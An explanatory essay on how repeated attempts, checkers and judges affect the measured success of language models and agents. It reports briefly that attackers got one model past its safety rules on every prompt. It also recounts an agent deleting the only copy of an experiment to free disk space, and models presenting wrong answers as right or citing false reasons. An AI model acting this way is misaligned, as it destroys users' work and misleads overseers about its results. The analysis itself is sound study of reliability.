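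Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that coverage can follow a power law at large k only if success chances have this distribution near zero. In their data, the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with more attempts, while the average across problems followed a power law. One model was an exception when attackers repeatedly tried to make it break its safety rules. The attacks eventually worked for every prompt, so the model had no group of very hard prompts, and coverage rose faster than any power law.

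Each failure is therefore evidence that the problem is hard. Under the power law, after k failed attempts at a problem, the next attempt has a chance of about b/k of succeeding. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that chance is roughly 0.4% after 100 failures, compared with 27% for the first attempt at a random problem. This decline comes from averaging over tasks of different difficulty, which may also explain the falling hazard rate in METR's data.

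The power law also implies that enough attempts will solve everything, which is too optimistic if a model has no real chance on some tasks. If it can't solve any of a fifth of the tasks, for example, its coverage can't rise above 80%. On a set of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B's coverage rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000, but every Pythia model stayed at zero. *Large Language Monkeys* suggests that Pythia's training included too little code.

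No number of failures can prove that the chance of success is zero. If a model fails all 32 attempts at a task, its chance of success could still be as high as about 9%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 10,000 failures, the upper limit is 0.03%. Repeated failures may also be due to an error in the task. On a set of school maths problems, Llama-3-70B-Instruct made 10,000 attempts at each problem and found the listed answer to all but one, whose listed answer was wrong.

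### Thirty-two attempts at terminal tasks

Agents working on software show the same rise in coverage. In *Large Language Monkeys*, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a 2024 model, solved 15.9% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

More recently, *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested three models as agents in a computer's command line, where they configured systems, repaired code and processed data. Two of the models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, have nine billion parameters each and can run on a consumer device. The third, GLM-5.2, has 744 billion. Each model attempted every task 32 times, with a fresh container for each attempt.

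| | TBLite (100 tasks) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, one attempt | 42.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 32 attempts | 85.0% | 56.2% |
| Tmax-9B, one attempt | 55.1% | 31.5% |
| Tmax-9B, 32 attempts | 84.0% | 61.8% |
| GLM-5.2, one attempt | 72.8% | 62.3% |

With 32 attempts, Tmax-9B beat a single attempt by GLM-5.2 on TBLite and nearly matched it on Terminal-Bench. This is good evidence that small models can complete many tasks they usually fail. But the successful attempts were identified by the benchmark's grader, and a user without such a grader would need another way to find them.

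The comparison with GLM-5.2 also depends on the program around the model. Suvarna and colleagues tried four such programs on TBLite, and GLM-5.2's average score for a single attempt ranged from 72.8% to 84.2%. With the best program, it did as well as Tmax-9B did with 32 attempts. Those 32 attempts may also take more computation than one by GLM-5.2, which uses 40 billion of its parameters at a time. If attempts by both models were equally long, the 32 would take about seven times as much.

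Difficulty varied greatly between tasks here too. Qwen3.5-9B solved only 56.2% of Terminal-Bench tasks within 32 attempts, whereas it would have solved practically all of them if its chance on every task had been 21.6%. It failed all 32 attempts at a task involving a web service with login tokens, while GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times. The task was therefore solvable, but the small model's chance on it was low or zero. Larger models also benefit from repetition, and GLM-5.2 reached 92.0% on TBLite with 32 attempts.

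Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training on terminal tasks. On TBLite, the training raised the single-attempt score by 13 points but made no real difference to coverage after 32 attempts. It seems mostly to have made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve occasionally. On Terminal-Bench, Tmax-9B still solved five more tasks than Qwen3.5-9B after 32 attempts, so the training may also have enabled it to solve a few new tasks.

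### Lucky guesses

Coverage can rise because a model guesses correctly without solving the problem. Pythia-160M, a very small model, gave the right answer to 0.27% of the competition maths problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. Many of these problems have small whole numbers as answers, so a model that produces enough numbers will get many of them right by chance.

Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025), in *Keep Guessing?*, tested this with a method that submits the most common answers from the benchmark's training problems, starting with the most frequent, without using the question. The method did better than every Pythia model they tested. They also read ten Pythia-12B solutions that ended in the right answer and found that the reasoning was wrong in nine.

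Stronger models beat the guessing method, but by less than their coverage suggests. With 1,000 attempts per problem, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 97% coverage. Guessing alone reached 73%, and ten answers from the model followed by 990 guesses reached 91%. Replacing those 990 guesses with model answers added only six percentage points. On a set of factual questions, guessing overtook the models given enough attempts.

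The guessing method has an advantage because it never submits the same answer twice, while a model often does. A rare success can also come from sound reasoning rather than luck. In *Large Language Monkeys*, people checked the reasoning behind 105 correct answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to school maths problems and found more than 90% of it sound. On problems the model solved at most 10% of the time, the reasoning was sound in 11 of 15 cases, and three of the other four came from the one problem whose listed answer was wrong.

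Guessing still affects how to read the coverage curves. Some of the problems that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved only after thousands of attempts may be lucky guesses. Schaeffer and colleagues' maths data came from Pythia models, so part of their long tail of hard problems may reflect how common each answer is. Their mathematical argument holds either way, but the tail would be weaker evidence about problem-solving.

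Solutions to long tasks are much harder to guess. An agent won't produce a Lean proof with hundreds of lemmas or a working web service by trying common answers. Results on long tasks with thorough checks are therefore better evidence of ability than results on questions with short numerical answers, but there are fewer of them.

### Different models, same failures

If one model keeps failing, a developer can try another. This helps if the second model does better on the tasks the first one still fails, but the same tasks tend to be hard for different models. Iyengar compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Google's Gemma-7B on the 128 maths problems. Their success rates on individual problems had a correlation of 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. On 38 of the problems, both models succeeded less than 5% of the time. Sharing the attempts between the two models raised success by 1.6 percentage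 points, compared with about 5 points if their failures had been independent.

Software agents show some of the same pattern. Developers have submitted results from 175 systems to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues, and 26 of the issues remain unsolved by any system. Some of these may be faulty tasks. But Iyengar also fitted a power law to the results of some of the systems and used it to predict how many issues the whole pool would solve. In every test, the prediction was too high on average, by 0.5 to 3.6 points.

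Models that fail the same question often give the same wrong answer, so a majority vote can select it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, which was lower than the best single model's 90.5%.

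*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found similar agreement on general benchmarks, strongest among the more accurate models. Some of this agreement has an obvious cause, such as two models being built on the same base model. But one model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

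With a good checker, only one model in a group has to be right, so agreement on wrong answers does no harm by itself. On the Colombian questions, a perfect checker would have raised accuracy from 84.3% to 98.4%. But these were multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by chance, so that figure would probably be lower on long tasks.

### Random errors and consistent ones

Errors from a single model can also be consistent or random. Averaging many readings of a clock that runs five minutes fast won't correct the error, but if each reading is instead off by a random amount, the average will be close to the right time. Statisticians call the consistent part of an error bias and the random part variance, and averaging reduces only the variance.

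Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured both in language models, usually with at least 30 samples per question. They split the total error into

error = bias² + variance

and calculated the share that came from variance. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on tasks including science questions and software bugs. The more a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. On the questions with the longest reasoning, variance dominated.

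Questions that need long reasoning are usually harder, so the pattern could reflect difficulty instead of length. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment, which groups questions by average reasoning length, can't settle this. Hägele and colleagues also compared shorter and longer answers to the same question, and found that the longer ones had a clearly higher share of variance and about the same accuracy. This holds the question fixed, but it can't show that length causes the variance, since a model may reason for longer because it is already confused.

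They also tested averaging directly, using 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question. Averaging E answers reduced the variance to about 1/E of its original size and left the bias unchanged, as theory predicts. They consider this impractical for agents acting in the world, because the state usually can't be reset between attempts. This objection is weaker for agents working in a sandbox, where the state often can be reset.

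The share of error that comes from variance is only indirectly relevant to whether repeated attempts help. On a single pass-or-fail test with success chance p, the average squared error is 1 − p. Its two parts are bias² = (1 − p)² and variance = p(1 − p), so the share from variance is p. That share is zero for the steady agent, which always solves the same half of its tasks, and 50% for the erratic agent, which solves each task half the time.

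If an agent has a 1% chance of solving each task, variance makes up only 1% of its error. The rest is bias, so averaging or voting would be useless. But with a perfect checker and 300 attempts per task, the agent would solve 95% of the tasks. The share of variance therefore indicates whether averaging can help, but it is a poor guide to whether searching with a checker can.

A model can also fail in many different ways without reaching the right answer, as GPT-6 Astra may have done in its 172 failed attempts at 56 Erdős conjectures. The share of error due to variance doesn't measure how often a model fails, because it is a ratio. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that this share can be high even when both bias and variance are tiny.

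Larger models made fewer errors overall. In the Qwen3 family, the errors of larger models were more consistent on easy general-knowledge questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. If that second trend holds for current models, averaging should help them somewhat more on hard questions. Some errors still stay consistent, as on the hard steps in Checkers Jumping, where step voting failed.

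### Telling rare successes from none

To measure how much repeated attempts help on long tasks, researchers would need to run one current agent many times, independently, on each task. The tasks should range from minutes to days of human work, and a person or another system should already have completed each one, to rule out broken tasks. Each run would need a fresh environment and a checker that rarely accepts wrong results.

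The researchers could run the agent 32 times on each task, then another 300 times on each task it never solved. If it had a 1% chance of solving each of these remaining tasks on each run, it would solve about 95% of them at least once in the second round. If it solved almost none, its chances would be far lower or zero, and retrying would be a poor way to solve them.

The comparison between short and long tasks matters most. If long tasks mainly give random errors more chances to occur, the agent should succeed less often as tasks get longer but still solve most of them given enough attempts. If long tasks are more likely to contain something the agent always gets wrong, the group of tasks with no successes should grow with length and stay large in the second round.

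Existing data can't settle whether further attempts reach new answers. *Large Language Monkeys* made 250 attempts per software issue, but with a model from 2024, and 11.3% of the issues had tests that gave inconsistent results. Iyengar found no public release with more than about 25 graded runs of one agent on each SWE-bench issue. He has published software for collecting more but has not run it, because 64 runs on each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified would total 32,000.

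## Whether right answers can be told from wrong ones

With 10,000 attempts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct found a right answer to 98% of the 128 competition maths problems. But a user has to submit one answer, and Iyengar found that the accuracy of a majority vote among the model's answers stayed near 43%. On more than half of the problems, the model produced the right answer at least once, but the majority vote picked a wrong one.

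### The limit on search with an imperfect checker

Suppose an agent keeps attempting a task and submits the first result that its checker accepts. Each attempt succeeds with probability p. The checker accepts a right result with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f. The chance that an attempt produces a right result and the checker accepts it is

a = τp

and the chance that it produces any result the checker accepts is

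s = τp + f(1 − p)

The agent submits something within N attempts with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. Because the attempts are independent, an accepted result is right with probability a/s whenever it arrives. Multiplying the two gives the chance of submitting a right result:

S_N = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Iyengar derives the same formula for an agent that makes all N attempts and then picks one of the accepted results at random. As N grows, S_N approaches a/s, the precision ceiling.

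If an agent's result has probability p of being right, the odds that it is right are p to 1 − p. Acceptance by a checker multiplies those odds by τ/f, where τ is the share of right results the checker accepts and f is the share of wrong results it accepts. A checker that accepts 90% of right results and 5% of wrong ones therefore multiplies the odds by 18. If the agent succeeds half the time, about 95% of accepted results are right, but if it succeeds 1% of the time, only about 15% are.

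| Success chance per attempt (p) | Precision ceiling with τ = 0.9 and f = 0.05 | False acceptance rate needed for a 95% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 67% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.005% |

At p = 1%, an agent with the poor checker submits a result after 17 attempts on average, and 85% of its submissions are wrong. With a perfect checker, it would need 100 attempts on average, and every submission would be right. The poor checker therefore makes the search for a right answer look faster than it is.

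False rejections do much less damage than false acceptances, which end the search with a wrong answer. If the checker never accepts a wrong result, the maximum success rate is 100% even if it rejects half of the right ones, and the agent only needs twice as many attempts.

It is also hard to show that a checker is good enough. Showing with 95% confidence that it accepts fewer than 0.05% of wrong results requires testing it on about 6,000 wrong results with no false acceptances. Collecting that many is easy for short answers but expensive if each result takes an agent several hours to produce.

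### Why long tasks need better checkers

Agents are less likely to succeed on longer tasks, so the same checker gives worse results on them. The next table applies the previous table's checker to Ord's two models of how success declines with task length, on the assumption that all tasks of a given length are equally hard.

| Task length, relative to the 50% horizon | Ceiling with a constant hazard rate | Ceiling with a falling hazard rate (k = 0.6) |
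|---|---|---|
| Equal | 95% | 95% |
| Twice | 86% | 91% |
| Four times | 55% | 82% |
| Eight times | 7% | 64% |

The table also assumes that the checker's error rates stay the same as the work gets longer, and they may not. Longer work has more places where the checker could miss a mistake, but it also gives a serious mistake more chances to cause a visible fault.

Checking parts of the work can avoid much of this decline. On the 500-step task with 99% accuracy per step, only 0.66% of finished attempts are right, so at most 11% of the finished attempts this checker accepts are right. If the agent instead checks every step and repeats it until the checker accepts the result, the odds that a step is right rise from 99 to 1 before checking to 1,782 to 1 afterwards. All 500 accepted steps are then right about 76% of the time, because the same checker is now applied to results that are nearly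 always right.

Retrying individual steps only works if the checker is as reliable on a single step as on finished work. In Lean it often is, because each lemma has its own statement to check the proof against. In a software project, an early design choice may look fine until a much later step depends on it.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that imperfect checkers limit what repeated attempts can achieve. They used two sets of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP, whose original tests are fairly thin. Using much fuller tests that other researchers had written, they counted how many programs passed the original tests but were still wrong. They collected at least 200 programs from each model per HumanEval exercise and 50 per MBPP exercise.

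One exercise asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a function that also cut off everything after the decimal point, so 2.5 became 2. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

The weaker a model was, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. For many of the weaker models, this share was so large that even unlimited attempts would not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study.

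Stroebl and colleagues then penalized wrong answers. A right program earned one point, a wrong program that passed the tests lost a fixed number of points, and submitting nothing scored zero. Attempts themselves carried no penalty. When a wrong program lost four points, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. When the penalty was high enough, the best policy was to make no attempts.

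The best limit on attempts is low because tasks vary in difficulty, so the tasks left after a few rejections are mostly hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model that uses values measured from Llama 3.1 8B. Llama succeeds in 87% of attempts on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and in 13% of attempts on the rest. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

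| Attempt | Tests accept a right program | Tests accept a wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| First | 56% | 11% |
| Second, if they rejected the first | 26% | 19% |
| Third, if they rejected both earlier ones | 15% | 21% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the model should stop after two attempts, because a third is more likely to do harm than good. If the harm is twice the good, it should stop after one. With unlimited attempts, it would submit a right program for 72% of tasks and a wrong one for the other 28%.

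These exercises take only a few lines of code and the models are old, so the exact limits are weak evidence about current agents. Stroebl and colleagues also could not explain why the best number of attempts was much higher for Code Llama and Cohere's Command models, especially when the penalty for wrong answers was low. Much of the effect came from exercises with particularly weak tests, which suggests that better tests would raise the limits considerably. The formula does not depend on the type of task.

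### Better models make mistakes that are harder to catch

Iyengar repeated part of this analysis with 17 models on HumanEval and measured the false acceptance rate, f. It rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% of wrong programs for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. The pattern was the same on MBPP.

This is compatible with the finding that weaker models' accepted programs are more often wrong, because the two studies divide by different totals. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of *accepted* programs that were wrong, and Iyengar measured the share of *wrong* programs that the tests accepted. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time, the strong one is right 90% of the time, and each writes 1,000 programs. The tests accept about 14 wrong programs and 100 right ones from the weak model, so 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. They accept about 31 wrong programs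 and 900 right ones from the strong model, so 3% of its accepted programs are wrong.

A strong model's mistakes are probably closer to correct programs, and thin tests miss them more easily. Switching to a better model therefore improves the results less than the formula predicts with a fixed f. If the tests had still accepted only 1.5% of the strong model's wrong programs, about 0.2% of its accepted programs would have been wrong, instead of the actual 3%. A developer who changes the model has to measure f again.

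The problem is easier to fix when a checker gives each answer a score. Iyengar tested 19 reward models, which are trained to score answers, on the MATH-500 set of maths problems. With 16 of them, wrong answers from a larger Llama model passed a fixed threshold more often than wrong answers from a smaller one. When he set a separate threshold for each Llama model, so that 90% of its right answers passed, this was true of only nine of the 19, which is what chance would produce. This fix doesn't work for a test suite that only passes or fails programs, because there is no threshold to adjust.

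### When more judges don't help

A second checker would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. If two such checkers, each with τ = 0.9 and f = 0.05, both had to accept a result, they would let through only 0.25% of wrong results and still accept 81% of right ones. At p = 1%, this would raise the ceiling from 15% to 77%.

Real judges tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar studied published verdicts from eight language models on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, a judge picked at random accepted 51% of the wrong answers. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, that share would have been about 15%.

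A majority vote among judges can then make matters worse. Suppose 40% of wrong answers are easy to spot, and each judge accepts these 5% of the time. The other 60% are convincing, and each judge accepts these 75% of the time. A single judge accepts 47% of wrong answers overall. With many judges, the majority rejects almost all of the easy ones and accepts almost all of the convincing ones, so it accepts about 60%. If every judge accepts the same 90% of right answers, voting doesn't change the share of right answers accepted. For a model that is right 40% of the time, the ceiling on accuracy therefore falls from 56% to 50%.

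In general, adding judges lowers the ceiling when it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. Iyengar compared a single call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine calls, using MATH-500 and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Effect of nine calls instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 3% more | 7% more |
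| Wrong answers accepted | 5% more | 25% fewer |
| Average precision ceiling | 72%, unchanged | from 57% to 64% |

On MATH-500, the nine calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems, but the changes were small and mostly cancelled out. The extra judges did not help there, but they did little harm. On GPQA they clearly helped, and raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points with 64 answers per question.

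The best way to choose an answer also differed between the two sets. Weaver, which combines many weak checkers into one score, chose the right answer for 86% to 93% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA it chose correctly about 43% of the time, and a single judge did better. Iyengar recommends first testing the options on a small sample of tasks with known answers.

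An agent can also do worse with a checker than without one. In Iyengar's study of an agent on SWE-bench Verified, the agent fixed 32.5% of issues with one attempt at each. When only the repairs that a language model judged more likely right than wrong were submitted, this fell to 25.1%, because the judge rejected good repairs and the agent had no second attempt. That score counts a withheld repair as no better than a bad one, which is often too harsh.

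### Judging long runs

Most of this evidence concerns short answers. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models can judge longer work, using 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, worked at the command line or analysed biological data. The paper describes the runs as 20 to 200 steps long, but the biology runs averaged ten.

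Two people read each run separately and marked the first mistake. A step counted as a mistake if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time and led away from any path to a solution. The two readers agreed fairly well on whether a run contained a mistake and where it was, and a third person settled disagreements.

Mistakes were often hard to see from the end of a run. In 84% of the failed software and command-line runs, the last step looked correct. After their first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed anything wrong. Software agents recovered far more often than command-line agents, apparently because failing tests and error messages exposed their mistakes. Rahman and colleagues call the comparisons between fields preliminary, however.

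They then gave 1,423 of the runs to six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked each to find the first mistake, if there was one. No model found the exact step in more than a third of the faulty software or command-line runs. This matters for checking every step, because a judge that can't locate the mistake can't identify which step the agent should repeat. Counting answers within three steps of the mistake raised the best score on software runs from 27% to 49%.

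The models did better when they only had to detect whether a run contained a mistake, but they either flagged many good runs or missed many bad ones. The table below gives rates for two of the judges, derived from the published figures. The last column shows the precision ceiling for an agent that succeeds 10% of the time.

| Judge and type of run | Good runs accepted (τ) | Faulty runs accepted (f) | Ceiling at p = 10% |
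|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, software | 45% | 18% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 83% | 68% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5, command line | 20% | 2% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, command line | 49% | 8% | 41% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was barely useful as a judge of software runs, since picking a run at random would be right 10% of the time. GPT-5.5 was useful on command-line runs, but only because it rejected nearly every run. These rates are a rough guide to how well the judges recognise correct results, because the labels record whether a run contained a mistake, and agents sometimes recover from their mistakes.

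Rahman and colleagues say that judges detect failure more reliably in command-line runs than in software runs, and they conclude that detection does not get harder with length. They rely on the F1 score, which combines the share of faulty runs a judge catches with the share of flagged runs that are faulty. The best score was 88% on command-line runs and 70% on software runs. But three quarters of the command-line runs were faulty, compared with half of the software runs, so flagging every run would have scored 86% and 68%. The difference between the two fields therefore mostly reflects the share of faulty runs in each. The preprint also has a placeholder where it should show how length affects finding the first mistake within each field.

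Training a model specifically to judge attempts seems to help. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a four-billion-parameter model, on labelled software and command-line runs, and used it to choose among several attempts at each task.

| How the attempt was chosen | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash as judge | 80.9% | 77.4% |
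| Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Scout as judge | 90.2% | 78.0% |

Scout's advantage on Terminal-Bench is substantial, but the benchmark has only 89 tasks, so Scout's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro comes to about five tasks. On SWE-bench Verified the gain was small. Each task also had only about five attempts on Terminal-Bench and three on SWE-bench Verified, and single attempts usually succeeded. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well Scout would find one good run among a hundred bad ones.

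Even a perfect check of the final result can miss harm done along the way. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. It then finished its task, and the benchmark scored the run as solved.

### When people do the checking

In early 2026, Google researchers tried their maths agent, Aletheia, on 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open. The agent wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language, so Lean could not check them. A language model filtered the results down to 212 candidate solutions for people to assess, according to a summary of the study, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. The project ended with answers to 13 problems.

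About 94% of the candidates that passed the automatic filter therefore did not lead to one of those answers. People had to deal with roughly 16 candidates for each problem answered, even after the filter had removed most of the agent's work.

The figure of 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proofs, because only five of the 13 answers were seemingly new solutions, according to *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics. For the other eight, the agent found a solution that someone had already published. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) counts four autonomous solutions rather than five. By either count, the rate of new solutions was below 1%. The agent may have written correct proofs at a higher rate, because the filter could have discarded some.

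The website's list of open Erdős problems was unreliable. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) explains that it can be very hard to tell whether a problem is really open, because solutions are scattered through the literature. The researchers found published solutions to ten problems that the website had not marked as solved. Another problem that AI had solved, number 397, turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese competition. A correct proof may therefore add nothing new, and checking it only for errors won't reveal this.

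Larger searches produce more solutions for people to check. *Bolzano* (2026) describes a system that made 3,800 automated attempts at open questions in research papers. It produced a few hundred solutions, which its developers sent to the papers' authors. Four confirmed solutions concerned papers accepted at a leading conference in theoretical computer science, but many others remain unchecked. The number sent out is therefore an upper limit on the number of correct solutions, and people outside the project now have to identify which ones are correct.

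Careful refereeing takes far more effort per answer. Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project that tests AI on questions from its contributors' own unpublished research. In its second round, thirty experts reviewed 39 submissions from four AI systems, with two or three referees for each submission. Unlike a proof checker, they could ask for revisions and judge originality as well as correctness. But the experts would have to repeat this work for each new system, and reviewing a hundred attempts per problem this way would be impractical.

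### Formal proofs and the intended statement

Lean removes most of this burden because it almost never accepts an invalid proof. With f close to zero, the precision ceiling stays near 100% no matter how rarely the agent succeeds. Comparator, the program Adamczewski and Bloom used, checks each proof on a separate machine image that the agent can't alter. It also rejects a proof if the agent has changed any definition the theorem depends on.

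Formal checking rejects some good work. A model may find a correct argument and then fail to write it in Lean, sometimes because the argument uses a standard result that is not yet in Lean's library. This lowers τ and uses up attempts, but it does not let wrong proofs through. But if the missing result is too much work to recreate, every attempt at that problem will fail.

The larger risk is that the formal statement differs from the question people wanted to answer. An earlier search over 353 formal statements of Erdős problems produced valid proofs or disproofs of nine. Those nine belonged to seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of the seven as unambiguously resolved. In problem 741, "density" could mean several things, and the agent disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, while a third version is still open. In two other cases, the agent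 settled only some parts of the problem or a variant of it.

The risk of mistranslation depends on the subject. *OEIS Open* (2026) tests models on 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, which a language model had translated into Lean. These are relatively safe to translate because they mostly involve whole numbers and simple operations. Conjectures about more complicated objects depend on long chains of definitions, and a mistake in any definition can change the meaning.

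Misstated problems can also be easier than the real ones, so they make up a larger share of the successes than of the problems. Suppose that two of 100 formal statements contain an error that makes them trivial, and that the agent can prove 3% of the others. It will produce about five valid proofs, but two will be worthless because they prove the wrong statements. Repeated attempts can't correct this, since every attempt at a misstated problem starts from the same error.

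Catching such errors takes people much less work than catching errors in proofs. Language models had translated 18 of the 68 conjectures in Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, and Bloom compared each one with the original problem. He had to do this only once per conjecture, however many times the agents tried to prove it.

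## What conservative failure would require

People have to read so many wrong proofs because agents present them as right instead of reporting failure. Models often do this even when asked not to. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

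### How rare wrong answers must be

Suppose each run gives a right answer with probability r and a wrong one with probability w, and otherwise admits failure. If the user repeats the run until an answer comes, that answer is right with probability

r/(r + w)

An admitted failure only delays the answer, so the result is the same however many runs the user allows. The average wait is 1/(r + w) runs. The formula has the same form as the one for an outside checker, but here the agent decides which results to submit.

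| Right (r) | Wrong (w) | Admits failure | Average runs until an answer | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 85% | 7 | 33% |
| 5% | 0.05% | 94.95% | 20 | 99% |

Both agents would score 5% on an ordinary benchmark. The second is far more useful, although it takes three times as many runs to produce an answer.

For 99% of its answers to be right, the agent must give 99 right answers for every wrong one. If it succeeds on 5% of attempts, it can present only about one in 1,900 of its failures as a success.

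The agent must also have some chance of solving the task. If r is zero, every answer it gives is wrong, and with unlimited runs it will eventually give one. Suppose the second agent has its 5% chance on half of its tasks and no chance on the others, and w is 0.05% on all of them. With unlimited runs it answers every task, but only about half of its answers are right. If the user gives up after 100 runs, the agent answers 99% of the tasks it can solve and 5% of those it can't, and 94% of its answers are right. A limit on attempts therefore helps when nobody knows which tasks the agent can solve.

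Finally, w has to fall as fast as r when tasks get longer. The next table assumes a constant hazard rate, so a task twice as long has a success chance of 0.05^2.

| Task length | Right (r) | Chance that an answer is right if w stays at 0.05% | w needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | 99% | 0.05% |
| Twice as long | 0.25% | 83% | 0.0025% |
| Three times as long | 0.0125% | 20% | 0.00013% |

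In practice w would probably fall too, because a longer task gives the agent more chances to notice an error, but it may not fall fast enough. On the 500-step task with 99% accuracy per step, suppose the agent notices 99% of its errors and admits failure whenever it notices one. It gives a wrong answer only if it misses every error it made, and about 95% of the answers it gives are right. On a 1,000-step task, that share drops to 90%. If the agent notices only 90% of its errors, the figures are 60% and 36%. Each additional step is another chance to miss an error, so an agent has to get better at noticing errors as tasks grow. MAKER's rule of discarding suspect replies avoids much of this problem because it applies to one step at a time.

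### Models that answer "unprovable"

In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) found a pattern of failure that they call conservative. Their benchmark, PROLONG, uses Prolog, a programming language in which the user writes facts and rules and then asks whether a statement follows from them. In one example, employees may access a system if they are approved for it and have completed security training. Approval depends on other conditions, and the query is whether Alice may access the HR portal.

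The depth of a problem is the length of its longest chain of rules. Al-Negheimish and colleagues generated 100 programs at each even depth from 0 to 22. Each program came with one provable query and one unprovable query, which they made by altering a fact that the proof needed. Only one rule could establish each conclusion, so a model never had to choose between rules. The median program grew from 133 tokens at depth 0 to 62,000 at depth 22, well within the models' limits. An ordinary Prolog interpreter took at most about half a second per query.

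All eight models did very well on shallow problems, but most were no better than guessing beyond depth 10. GPT-5.5 did best, with 67% accuracy at depth 20. Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with it until depth 12 and was close to guessing at depth 22. A separate test on four open models showed that length and depth both matter. When every program had about 2,600 tokens, accuracy fell from 86% at depth 0 to 68% at depth 10.

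As the proofs got deeper, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 answered "unprovable" more and more often, whether or not that was correct. By depths 16 to 18, the overwhelming majority of their answers were "unprovable". GPT-5.5 had a milder form of the same bias.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's "unprovable" answers at depth 22 look cautious, though its results don't support that reading. If "unprovable" meant that the model had failed to find a proof, its few "provable" answers should nearly always have been right, and the results show no sign of this.

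| DeepSeek-V4-Pro's reply | 100 provable queries | 100 unprovable queries |
|---|---|---|
| "Unprovable" | 97 | 91 |
| Anything else | 3 | 9 |

If all 12 of the other replies were "provable", only three were right. Twelve replies are too few to show that the model did worse than chance, but they give no reason to trust it when it claims a proof. Its "unprovable" replies were no more informative, since only 91 of 188 (48%) were right.

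Retrying would not help. Suppose the model had these rates on every query, attempts were independent, and a user treated "unprovable" as an admission of failure and tried again. Within ten attempts, the model would answer "provable" at least once for 26% of the provable queries and 61% of the unprovable ones.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's reasons for rejecting queries were mostly false. When it rejected a provable query, it cited as missing a condition that was in the program. When it correctly rejected a query, it named the altered fact only 11% of the time. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 unprovable queries at depth 22. It named the altered fact in 34 of them, cited a provable fact as the reason in 21, and gave vague or no reasoning in 29. These counts are approximate because GPT-5.5 did the classification and the researchers checked only a tenth of it by hand.

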